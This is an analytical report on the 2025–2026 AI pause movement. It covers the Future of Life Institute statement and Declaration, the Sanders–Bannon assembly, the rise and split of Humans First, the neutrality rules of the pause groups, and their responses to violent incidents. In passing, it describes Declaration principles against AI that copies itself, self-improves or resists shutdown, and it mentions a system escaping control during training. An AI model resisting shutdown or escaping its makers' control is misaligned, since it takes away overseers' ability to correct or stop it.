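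## Working with left and right at once

Between October 2025 and September 2026, the Future of Life Institute recruited people who oppose one another on almost everything except AI. It first asked for their signatures, and by the end it had put Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon on the same stage. Another organisation, Humans First, took the harder approach of setting up a single group with a left wing and a right wing, and gave up the attempt within about two months.

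### A one-sentence statement

The institute's statement of October 2025 was one sentence long. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be done safely and controllably, as well as "strong public buy-in". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists some of the signatories, who included Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.)

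To sign, these people didn't have to meet one another, give their reasons or say how a prohibition would work. Bannon could sign because he distrusted technology billionaires, and a computer scientist could sign because she expected superintelligence to kill everyone. The sentence they signed also didn't mention China, on which Bannon and Sanders turned out to disagree completely.

A statement with a single demand is hard to misreport, even when unlikely allies attract attention to it. Transformer's headline and CNA's, *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*, both led with the most surprising names and still gave the demand accurately.

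For some signatories on the right, signing meant contradicting an administration they supported. One of them, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, had been among Trump's earliest backers and advisers. Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios had recently dismissed existential risk, and his AI adviser David Sacks had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering. Most of the public agreed with Moore, according to a poll released with the statement. Thirty percent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted confirmation that people could control it and make it safe before anyone developed it.

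### Ninety people in New Orleans

*Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes about 90 people arriving at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 for a three-day conference, without knowing who the other guests were. Max Tegmark, one of the founders of the Future of Life Institute, had invited them after a trial meeting in Manhattan. Nguyen dates the conference to early January, but the institute, which organised it, gives the dates as 26 to 28 January on its page *Keep The Future Human* (2026).

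That page lists two people from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and one from the American Civil Liberties Union. It also lists the head of AI governance at the Mormon church, a director of the feminist Women's Media Center, and Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after talking to a chatbot. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US and Connor Leahy, an adviser to ControlAI, are on it too, so the pause groups had a chance to argue for their own demands.

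The institute chose not to invite anyone from the AI industry. In 2017 it had drawn up an earlier set of 23 principles with the support of Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, all of whom now run companies racing to build AGI. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's futures programme, told Nguyen that companies' interests tend to dominate any meeting they attend because of their size and money. Keeping companies out also meant that everyone at the meeting had the same opponent, which probably helped.

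Richardson's *Keep the Future Human* gives a participant's account of how Anthony Aguirre opened the conference. Aguirre said companies had stopped treating AI as a tool and had begun a "race to replace" people, both as companions and as workers. He described the race to superintelligence as a race for power. In this frame, a chatbot that replaces a teenager's friends and a system that takes over from a government are parts of the same problem. A parent can accept the frame without believing that AI might kill everyone.

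The group discussions Richardson describes were about wealth and power, human dignity, and personal freedom and privacy. Human survival was not a main question. Joe Allen, who used to report on AI for Bannon's podcast, told Nguyen he was surprised by how quickly people agreed. His examples were that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and that AI should not be a legal person.

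The least popular position in the resulting declaration had the support of 94% of those present. If they voted on every principle, at least 94% of these political opponents backed a prohibition on superintelligence. Two things make this less surprising. People who accept an invitation from an AI safety organisation probably have some sympathy for its aims, and signatories of the draft only had to agree with the "spirit" of its principles.

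### What the Declaration asks for

The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. It has a preamble and 33 principles under five headings. (The New Orleans draft had 34 entries because it listed one principle twice.) The prohibition on superintelligence comes third, in almost the same words as the October statement.

| Heading | Principles | On superintelligence or loss of control | Others who might want these principles |
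|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | 7 | 6 | Consumer groups |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | 6 | 1 | Unions, opponents of monopoly |
| Protecting the Human Experience | 7 | 0 | Parents, churches |
| Human Agency and Liberty | 6 | 0 | Privacy groups, religious conservatives |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | 7 | 0 | Consumer groups, bereaved parents |
| Total | 33 | 7 | |

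The six principles under the first heading include a requirement for an off-switch on powerful systems and a rule against AI that can copy itself, improve itself without human help or resist being shut down. The seventh, under the second heading, is that AI must not irreversibly limit people's control over their future. Seven of the Declaration's 33 principles therefore deal with the pause groups' main fear, but only one would ban superintelligence.

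The other 26 principles offer a lot to parents. The Declaration would stop companies from exploiting children's emotional attachment to AI, require tests of whether chatbots increase suicidal thoughts, and make executives criminally liable for some products aimed at children. For religious conservatives, it defends family and faith communities and would ban legal personhood for AI. For civil libertarians, it includes a right for people to delete their personal data from training sets. It offers much less to climate activists, illustrators and the neighbours of data centres, since no principle mentions energy, water, data centres or copyright.

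Unions also seem to have wanted more. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the union federation, supported the "spirit" of the Declaration but attached its own statement. The institute said work must be central to any debate about AI and listed eight policies, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. Its statement does not mention superintelligence. The unions were apparently as worried about losing their message in a long list as a pause group would be, and a pause group could copy their simple remedy of attaching a separate statement.

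The prohibition itself became slightly weaker, perhaps only through a slip in the drafting. In October the signatories wanted scientists to agree that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". The Declaration says "can be done", which is easier to satisfy, because a company might persuade scientists that safe superintelligence is possible without showing that its own project will be safe.

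PauseAI got less from the Declaration than ControlAI did. The Declaration would let companies keep training systems more capable than today's, provided that these fell short of superintelligence and that the most autonomous ones passed an independent review. It also never mentions extinction. Its preamble lists risks to national security, prosperity, privacy and democracy, so a reader could agree with all of it without learning why some of the people who wrote it want superintelligence banned.

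### Was the demand diluted?

The institute itself gave the ban on superintelligence very little publicity. The press release for the Declaration, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), gives three principles as examples: no legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for some executives. Neither the press release nor Nguyen's long article mentions the ban. When Axios, NPR and Scripps News described the Declaration six months later, all three said it would keep people in control or protect their agency, and hold companies accountable, but none mentioned a ban.

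This goes beyond dilution, because most people who read about the Declaration would not have come across the demand at all.

The institute could have promoted the ban without making the Declaration look extreme. In a poll of 1,004 likely voters on the Declaration's website, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Slightly more supported protecting children from manipulative AI (73%) and making AI companies legally responsible (72%). Existential risk had done much worse in Trippenbach and colleagues' test of messages, but respondents to the institute's poll could support every proposal, and they were asked about a remedy rather than the danger itself.

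The Declaration was more useful for reaching organisations. By late November 2026, 313 organisations and 908 individuals had signed it. The first signatories included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. A PauseAI volunteer who visits a branch of the teachers' union can now say that its national leaders have endorsed a declaration in favour of prohibiting superintelligence. Many members won't have heard this before, but it's a better introduction than a leaflet about extinction.

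The October statement made clear to the public what the institute wanted. The Declaration put hundreds of organisations on record as opposing superintelligence, though the public learned very little about the subject from it. A single-issue group could reasonably want both, as long as it doesn't count the Declaration as publicity for its demand.

Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, cared more about putting pressure on legislators than about any particular principle. She missed the New Orleans meeting but helped with the drafting. She told Nguyen that her union could have campaigned on child safety alone but would have had limited influence, while a group that included other unions, churches and some of her political opponents might make legislators nervous. She called this a "key demanding coalition" and saw a statement of principles as only the start.

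Good relations with the right brought the institute at least one quick result. On 9 March, five days after it released the Declaration, it announced that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. Both projects concerned companion chatbots and did nothing about superintelligence, but they gave the institute contacts in a Republican state government.

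### Sanders and Bannon on the same stage

The Pro-Human Assembly took place in Washington on Tuesday 15 September 2026. The weekend before, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for AI development to slow down. On Monday, Trump had dismissed the idea that AI would destroy humanity as a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Nearly 300 people were in the ballroom, according to WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report. The speakers included Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn and Representative Chip Roy, the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal, Weingarten and the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Parents who had lost children to suicide after conversations with chatbots also attended, as did the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt.

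They hadn't all come for the same thing. Before the event, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, asked some of them what they hoped for. Weingarten wanted elected officials to give safety and innovation equal importance, citing as an example an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft to protect pupils' data. Garcia wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI. She feared it would pass a bad AI law instead of a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act, a social media bill. Neither asked for a ban on superintelligence in those interviews.

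Sanders told the audience that anyone racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes, and that the following week he and Greg Casar would introduce their bill to ban superintelligence. He also wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. He said Congress had been "asleep at the wheel" under both parties and called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing".

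Bannon spoke next, saying "We're not doomers" and then attacking the companies as fiercely as Sanders had. According to Scripps News, he accused them of hiding the danger of their products and of using the crisis to build "a moat, a cartel". He seemed to suspect that some companies were asking for safety rules to keep out competitors.

| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| What should happen | An immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Tougher restrictions, to gain time |
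| Who should act | Congress, with binding international rules | Trump, by executive action |
| China | Negotiate a treaty with Xi | Cut off chips and technology, and remove Chinese nationals from AI labs |
| The companies | Their leaders put profit before the public | They keep the gains and leave the public with the risk |

Sanders and Bannon's disagreement about China matters most to a pause group, because an international pause needs China's agreement. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, quotes Bannon's demand that the United States "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home. The Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, had said that weekend that Congress couldn't impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. Sanders's answer was to get China to stop too, while Bannon's was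 to make China too weak to catch up.

Bannon's plan could help a pause if chip controls worked well enough for American companies to slow down without fear, or if they gave Trump something to trade for a treaty. But no chip controls are perfect, and expelling every Chinese researcher from American laboratories would make it harder for the government to open negotiations about inspecting China's data centres. PauseAI could share a stage with Bannon, but it could not expect to get the treaty it wants if it adopted his China policy.

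The choice between Congress and the president is less fundamental, since a campaign can try both. Bannon said a law would take too long, which was a fair point while Republicans controlled Congress and the Speaker opposed a moratorium. But executive action depended on Trump, who had called the problem a hoax the day before. Allies who appear together can also undermine each other's appeals to different audiences. Bannon had a better chance than Sanders of changing Trump's mind, but Sanders's remark about the president's ignorance, made from the same stage, is unlikely to have helped.

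Some of the press made the event sound like a closer partnership than it was. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Architect Turns on Trump to Team Up With Bernie* said that the two men were "pairing up for a new advocacy project". They gave separate speeches at a conference organized by someone else, and NPR found little sign that they agreed about regulation.

The institute still gained a good deal. Reuters, the New York Times, NPR and Axios covered a one-day conference with a few hundred guests, mostly because of the two names. NPR, Axios and Scripps News also reported Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence. The Declaration already contained a similar demand, which had dropped out of its coverage. None of the three outlets mentioned that, but their audiences heard the demand from Sanders. At a mixed event, a demand may reach more people when one prominent speaker makes it his subject than when it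 appears in a document that everyone has signed.

The day after the Assembly, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *Hit the brakes*. The Assembly may have encouraged her, but the companies' own calls for a slowdown a few days earlier may have too. Sanders had announced his bill before the conference, so the Assembly gave it publicity but did not prompt it.

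### Humans First tries one organisation for both sides

Humans First began holding public meetings in March 2026. Its left-wing organisers were Alex McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, and Jeremy Ornstein, formerly of the climate group Sunrise Movement. On the right it had Joe Allen and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who co-founded Women for Trump and helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Its main campaign, which people on both sides could easily support, asked politicians to refuse money from big AI companies.

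A meeting that month in a Manhattan church annex showed how uneasy the combination was. Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, reported that the audience of more than 50 seemed to lean left. Some wore merchandise for the city's socialist mayor, and people stated their pronouns. Allen, who had voted for Trump, sat in a back corner and didn't speak. Meanwhile, the group's social media accounts were full of its conservative members.

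During the meeting, David Sacks shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel online and attacked the group as "a censorship power play". His post got more than 21 million views, and Musk then called the essay "troubling". According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, Schachtel claimed that people linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, had set up Humans First to make AI safety acceptable to conservatives.

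A month after the New York meeting, Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" under Kremer's leadership, which left no obvious place for a director of left-wing coalitions. "In theory, it was a great idea," Kremer said of the original plan in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), but she thought that in practice the left and the right used different vocabularies and worked in different ways. The attack on the group may also have contributed to the change, although she didn't give it as a reason.

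Humans First soon organised a letter that it could hardly have written before. More than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, sent it to him on 18 May. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the letter asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before companies release them. It warned of AI that could help to design biological weapons, break into essential infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, and compared powerful AI to nuclear systems and aviation. Sanders could not have signed the letter, and McCoy would have struggled to, because it praised Trump's leadership and described regulation as a way of putting America first.

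The letter's request was much weaker than the prohibition Bannon had endorsed seven months earlier. It would let a company train a system as powerful as it liked and require permission only to release it, so the test would come too late if the system escaped its makers' control during training. But Trump might conceivably agree to the request, although it still went beyond what his staff would accept. Even officials who supported testing had backed away from giving the government a veto.

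Bannon had now signed a statement supporting a ban and a request for testing, and in September he called for executive action and a quarantine of China. Signing a joint statement evidently doesn't commit an ally to campaign for the same thing next time. A pause group that wants him to support a ban will have to keep asking him.

The Future of Life Institute and Humans First both wanted help from left and right, but the institute asked for less cooperation. Weingarten and Bannon could meet for a day or sign the same statement while keeping their own organisations, vocabulary and supporters. Humans First expected its two wings to share a name, a social media account and an audience. Its failure doesn't prove that a mixed organisation is impossible, because it was only one attempt, by a new group under heavy attack. PauseAI US already has members with very different politics, though it unites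 them around one demand.

### The progressive objection

Some progressives think these alliances give power and respectability to people who will misuse both. Spitfire News cites the Kids Online Safety Act as an example. Blackburn, one of the bill's sponsors, strongly implied that its purpose was to stop children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read about LGBTQ people online. Yet a Humans First organiser pointed to Blackburn's plan for AI legislation as an example of a politician holding the industry to account. Blackburn also spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, so the objection applies to the institute's coalition too.

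Spitfire News is also concerned about who would enforce the laws. A bill to protect children may need Democratic votes to pass, but Democrats would then have no say over the powers it created. Trump's officials would enforce a federal law, and governors such as DeSantis could control the enforcement of state laws.

Surveillance was a related worry. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission before a child could have an account with a companion chatbot. To enforce the rule, companies would probably have to check everyone's age, perhaps by asking for identity documents. At the New York meeting, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether they were concerned about mass surveillance. The organisers were encouraging them to support a bill that might increase it.

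Weingarten and McCoy have both defended working with opponents, although neither was answering this objection. To keep children away from chatbots, Weingarten's union has worked with Moms for Liberty, a group that tries to remove LGBTQ themes and discussions of race from schools. According to Semafor, she said the two groups had disagreed about almost everything, but on this issue it was "us against [the] money". McCoy told the New York meeting that he talked to people whose politics he didn't share, and wanted to fight with them about other issues later, "not under the tyranny of Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

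McCoy's argument is persuasive if superintelligence could end every other political dispute. It gives people who think the danger is hype no reason to cooperate, and Spitfire News was openly sceptical about extinction. Weingarten's argument is more persuasive for people worried about chatbots now, but it leaves open what would happen if Moms for Liberty's allies enforced the law. Postponing the dispute over access to information would be little comfort to a gay teenager who lost that access this year.

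The objection is much weaker against a ban on superintelligence. A law against training such systems would give officials power over a few companies and their data centres, but not over what teenagers read. A single-issue group could therefore sign the October statement alongside Blackburn's supporters without helping the Kids Online Safety Act. Supporting a general package of AI rules would be riskier, because its child-safety clauses might contain powers the group had never considered.

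A group that keeps to one demand can still lend respectability to its allies. A transgender volunteer might accept that a ban on superintelligence would do her no harm and still refuse to attend a conference where Blackburn was an honoured guest. The institute's coalition could lose people this way without knowing why, since those who stay away rarely explain their absence.

### The conservative objection

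Progressives feared that Republicans would control the resulting laws, while conservative critics feared that Democratic donors would write them and that Republicans were lending respectability to a progressive project. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, accused the effective altruism movement of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while Democrats supplied most of its donors, staff and policies. Schachtel said the founders of Humans First had changed "the wrapper on a product".

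The accusation about the group's origins was partly true. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, had incubated Humans First and lent it money. The centre had earlier received money from Open Philanthropy, the foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Anton Leicht had warned in 2025 about a similar charge, astroturfing. The most prominent people spreading the accusation had their own interests, since Sacks was a venture capitalist and Musk ran an AI company.

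The source of the money doesn't show what the members believed. Allen had been warning Bannon's listeners about AI for years and told NBC News that he had not been "head-hunted and stooged". Kremer had a following long before she joined. She said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children, and that regulating AI fitted Trump's existing positions on the family.

The suspicion persisted after Humans First dropped the left and became a purely conservative group. The Washington Examiner raised it again on the day of the May letter. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had given nothing to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First had separated from the centre before she arrived, and that she was raising money herself. If she finds enough conservative donors and publishes their names, Schachtel's charge will be much harder to repeat.

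## Setting limits and breaking with allies

Amy Kremer had to answer questions about money that, by her account, had stopped years before she joined Humans First. Any single-issue group can expect similar questions about its allies. Most of the pause groups have written rules that separate their own position from everyone else's, and they have needed those rules mainly when dealing with elections and violence.

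### What PauseAI UK's rules can prevent

PauseAI UK relies on three safeguards. Its name states its demand, it uses politically neutral language, and it takes no position on issues other than AI. The group expects to be tempted to weaken its message, because doing so often brings quick rewards, and it is glad that its name commits it to a strong one.

A group with "pause" in its name would find it difficult to drop that demand quietly. If it began asking only for a regulator, its banners would still carry the word. A partner writing a joint press release also has to print "pause" whenever it lists the organisers. But reporters can repeat the name and still misunderstand the group, because the name doesn't specify which systems should stop, why, or when they could start again.

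The name Pause AI is also easy to confuse with that of Stop AI, a more radical group. After an attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) introduced the two organisations together as "anti-AI groups with similar names". ControlAI's name has the opposite problem, because a company that wanted to build superintelligence carefully could use it too.

Neutral language matters to PauseAI UK because many of its members had never campaigned before, and it hopes to attract others who aren't very political. Its rule on neutral language covers its own leaflets and spokespeople but not what a partner's host says, as members found when they argued over a host's use of "techbro".

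Taking no position on other issues gives organisers a polite way to refuse requests. If one volunteer wants the group to sign a letter about Gaza and another wants it to support a rail strike, the organiser can turn both down without giving an opinion on either. But a guest speaker can still raise Palestine, as one did outside OpenAI's offices in 2024.

PauseAI UK interprets "single issue" fairly loosely. It is campaigning for a British law to make AI developers liable for harm, which it considers the most useful law the UK could realistically pass soon, and is building a coalition to support it. It has also proposed amending a cyber security bill so that the government's AI Security Institute hears about attacks that use AI in new ways. The group argues that such measures reduce risk and earn it credibility with politicians. The measures all concern AI safety, so they fit its single-issue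 rule, but they also attract partners who may not want a pause. For example, a consumer organisation could join the liability campaign to help people already harmed by chatbots, and leave once the law passed.

### Rules at the other groups

PauseAI's international values include "No partisan politics" and "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires". The second lets members worry about extinction, hacking or democracy, as long as they all want a pause. The group says AI safety isn't very partisan "yet" and hopes to keep it that way.

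PauseAI also allows its members to use AI, and uses it to translate its website. It wants to avoid "purity spirals", in which activists compete to be the most hostile to the technology. This policy might irritate illustrators who refuse to use chatbots, but it should stop PauseAI's members from expecting one another to refuse too after marching with those illustrators.

A charter dated 26 March, four weeks after the London march, sets out how PauseAI's federation works (PauseAI Global, 2026). Chapters share a mission, values and message but otherwise have considerable freedom. A new local group needs approval before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on its website. PauseAI US is outside the federation, but few people who read about "PauseAI" in a newspaper will know that.

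PauseAI has an eight-rule code for demonstrations. Protesters promise to be nonviolent, obey the law, avoid offensive language and say nothing that might damage the movement's message or reputation. The last rule, "Action over doom", is to focus on solutions.

PauseAI US is stricter still. Its volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and follow the law. Organisers check the signs at its protests and reject some, such as those that show blood or use a figure of speech that someone could take as a threat. One volunteer's job is to keep the pavement clear.

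These rules apply only at the groups' own protests. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US spoke at the San Francisco march in March 2026, where, according to Transformer, one sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", referring to the chips that train AI models. PauseAI US's own stewards might have rejected that sign. PauseAI was a partner in the July march, where Michaël Trazzi led chants of expletives that PauseAI's code would forbid. PauseAI's values and protest code do not cover the choice of partners or guest speakers, although those choices did the most to shape the London march.

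ControlAI calls itself strictly non-partisan and mainly judges policies rather than people. It refuses to back measures that ignore the extinction risk, including both the deregulation of AI development and moratoriums on data centres. Deregulation appeals mostly to the right and moratoriums mostly to the left, so refusing both helps the group look even-handed. However, it can't stop a senator from quoting its warnings in a speech supporting a moratorium.

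Stop AI is strict about violence, but it campaigns on more than one subject. In a September 2025 copy of its proposal, it demands a permanent ban on AGI and a ban on all AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Members of each profession could also vote to keep AI tools out of their work, and ideally every profession would unionise to hold the vote. Allies can hardly dilute a programme that already includes so many of their demands, but conservatives who dislike unions would have a reason to stay away even if they feared extinction.

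| Group | Political neutrality | Conduct at protests | Partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | No partisan politics | Nonviolent and legal | |
| PauseAI UK | Non-partisan, with neutral language | Nonviolent | |
| PauseAI US | Tight control of its own message | Nonviolent and legal, with checks on signs | Does not work with Stop AI |
| ControlAI | Non-partisan, and no policies that ignore extinction | Holds no protests | |
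| Stop AI | Demands also cover jobs, surveillance and AI images | Nonviolent, but may break the law | Refuses activists who plan violence |

Blank cells mean that the rules described here don't deal with partners. Two of the five groups have rules on partners, and those rules are about violence or lawbreaking. None of the five has published a test for partners whose wider politics its members can't stand.

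### Elections

A group can easily stay neutral between parties when their candidates agree about AI or ignore it. Neutrality is harder when one candidate understands the danger and needs help. If the group endorses her, it will have to answer for her views on other issues, such as housing and Israel, and its allies may support her opponent.

This happened to AI safety advocates in North Carolina's fourth district. In the Democratic primary of 3 March 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee faced Nida Allam, a county commissioner who had worked on Bernie Sanders's presidential campaigns. Sanders endorsed Allam and attacked billionaire-funded super PACs at her rally in Durham, according to Michigan Public's *North Carolina Democrats latest to chart future of the party* (2026).

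Fox News (2026) reported that Foushee had more than $1.6 million in support from Jobs and Democracy PAC, which campaigns for AI regulation. The Intercept (2026) identified Anthropic as a backer of the PAC. The PAC appears to be the one Understanding AI describes as led by Brad Carson, a prominent AI safety advocate. Allam had nearly $2 million in support from progressive groups.

Foushee led Allam 49.2% to 48.2% in an early count reported by Bloomberg Government's *First House Primaries Rattle Incumbents, Tee Up Runoff Elections* (2026). The result was close enough for Allam to ask for a recount, but she conceded. "The AI lobby just bought their first seat in Congress," she said, according to WUNC (2026). It is impossible to tell whether the PAC's money decided the race, because the margin was so narrow and both sides had large sums behind them.

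In her remark, Allam treated people who wanted AI regulated as part of the AI industry. This was hard to rebut because an AI company had helped to pay for the campaign. Safety advocates had entered the race to elect someone who would regulate AI, and Foushee listed regulating AI among her priorities. By the last few days of the race, the advocates were also involved in an argument about a war, because Allam had released an advertisement linking Foushee's AI money to the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, which had begun the previous weekend.

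In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the AI safety bill SB 1047, ran against Saikat Chakrabarti, once Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff. Chakrabarti lost in the June primary. With about half the votes counted, SFist's *Wiener and Chan Look Likely to Be Headed to November Ballot* (2026) reported 41.3% for Wiener, 28.6% for the city supervisor Connie Chan and 14.9% for Chakrabarti. Wiener beat Chan in November. He led 55% to 44% with 57% of the vote counted when KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race* reported her concession.

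Organised labour supported Chan against Wiener, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026). Yet the actors' union had endorsed Wiener's AI bill in 2024. A safety group can work well with unions on a bill and later find that much of the labour movement wants the bill's author to lose. Electing a sympathetic candidate also does not guarantee that AI will be his priority. In his victory statement, Wiener mentioned AI after housing, health care, clean energy and high-speed rail.

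Super PACs, politicians, unions and broad progressive organisations took sides in these races. The reports don't name PauseAI US, ControlAI or Stop AI as backing anyone. Understanding AI cites both races as cases where AI safety groups and the Sanders camp supported rival candidates, but it doesn't name the safety groups that backed Wiener. Allam's supporters included the Sunrise Movement, the kind of climate group that pause campaigners might want as an ally.

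Staying out of the North Carolina race looks wise in hindsight. Six months later Sanders announced his bill to ban superintelligence, and a pause group that had spent the spring attacking the candidate he backed would have had a harder time approaching his staff. Campaign spending had also achieved very little elsewhere, according to Fortune (2026), although AI-related super PACs on both sides had spent more than $50 million in 35 elections by late June.

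But a group that stays neutral by never helping or opposing a candidate can't reward politicians who take risks for it, while the industry's super PACs can. One compromise is to ask every candidate the same question about a pause, publish the answers and leave the choice to voters.

Humans in Control (2026), a newer group that wants an international agreement against uncontrollable AI, plans something similar for the 2028 presidential primaries. Its volunteers will question candidates of both parties at events in the early-voting states. The group has two legal arms, one for public education and one for work involving candidates. American law doesn't allow the education arm to fund the candidate work. This arrangement is legal, but voters will still see one organisation. The group accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies but not from their founders or top executives, which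 should help if a candidate accuses it of belonging to the AI lobby.

Humans in Control also worries that its volunteers will start advocating policies that don't reduce the risks it cares about. It uses training, community agreements and clear public messages to prevent this, and admits it is too early to judge how well its organising works.

A group's neutrality rules can't stop one party from adopting its demand. Sanders and Casar are both on the left in Congress. If only Democrats support their ban, a pause group that praises it will look partisan to Republicans even if it never mentions a party.

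### How PauseAI and Stop AI separated

Before Sam Kirchner co-founded Stop AI, he organised protests under the name "No AGI". On 12 February 2024, No AGI and PauseAI US held a joint protest outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. PauseAI US did most of the organising, and the protest followed its rules.

Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to go further, for instance by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI's leaders refused. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. The two men founded Stop AI later that year, and in October it announced a sit-in to block OpenAI's entrance. One of its organisers stressed in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that the protest would be peaceful and that the group would not work with anyone who had other plans.

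Stop AI defends lawbreaking by citing the example of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads, and research suggesting that peaceful movements usually win once 3.5% of the population actively takes part. That research was about overthrowing tyrannical governments, so it is weak evidence about AI policy.

### After the threat to OpenAI's staff

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside after callers warned police that Kirchner was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. A copy of WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the statements both groups then made.

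Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member earlier that week for refusing him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group had kept him from the money, expelled him, told the police about its concerns, and warned security teams at the big AI companies. The alleged victim told The Atlantic that Kirchner had said "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner disappeared, and in April 2026 Goldman reported that he was still missing.

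Stop AI had promised in its proposal to condemn anyone who turned violent, and it kept that promise when one of its founders did. Its statement ended "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", which a reader on the forum found very inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had feared for their safety.

PauseAI US condemned the threat and said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. It also disclosed the protest it had held with Kirchner 21 months earlier. This was sensible, since Transformer mentioned the protest the following week in its guide to the groups. PauseAI US had broken with Kirchner early and for a reason it could state in one sentence, but it still had to explain the connection.

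### After the attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 somebody attacked Sam Altman's house with an incendiary weapon, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the violence and said he had joined about two years earlier, written 34 messages and never held a role or attended an event. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. They banned him after the attack, and one moderator began deleting his posts before colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

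Stop AI said the suspect had also joined its online forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When someone told him firmly that it would, he stopped posting. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it may also have kept anyone there from learning what he was thinking. PauseAI pointed out that no organisation can control everyone who joins a public server.

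Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who has long followed both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, answered that campaigners for a pause are very different from people who want to destroy technology by force, and that ignoring public concerns can make violence more likely. PauseAI similarly argues that frightened people are more dangerous alone than in a peaceful movement.

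One suspect is too little evidence to settle this disagreement. Transformer notes that climate activists have warned of catastrophe for decades without the violence against oil executives that one might expect from Weiss-Blatt's theory. Campaigners can still avoid language that sounds like an instruction to commit violence. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman in 2025, about two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement, when clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

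### Sharing marches again

PauseAI US refuses to work with Stop AI, but the two groups have still taken part in the same events when others organized them. Elmore spoke at the Stop the AI Race march on 21 March 2026, four months after PauseAI US's statement, and Stop AI also took part. PauseAI and Stop AI were both partners in the larger march that July, three months after the attack on Altman's home.

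Changes at Stop AI may have made this easier. The group says it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are deeply committed to nonviolence. PauseAI US could also argue that attending a third party's march isn't the same as organising one with Stop AI. The distinction is fair, but a reporter covering the next threat might not make it. A group that wants to keep the distinction could publish it beforehand and ask the organisers of any shared march to forbid illegal action that day.

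### Breaking over politics

PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about what to demand as well as about tactics. Stop AI believes that nobody can ever prove AGI safe, so it wants a permanent ban and the destruction of existing models as capable as GPT-4. PauseAI would let development resume under safety rules. But PauseAI attributes the split to a disagreement over illegal protest, and does not cite the difference in demands or anyone's views on other political questions.

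There seems to be no clear case so far of a pause group leaving a partner over the partner's wider politics, although Extinction Rebellion's American activists did split over such a dispute. The closest case is Humans First, but it dropped its own left wing rather than an outside partner, and Kremer blamed differences in vocabulary and ways of working. PauseAI UK marched without Pull the Plug in November, but there is no reported sign of a quarrel between them.

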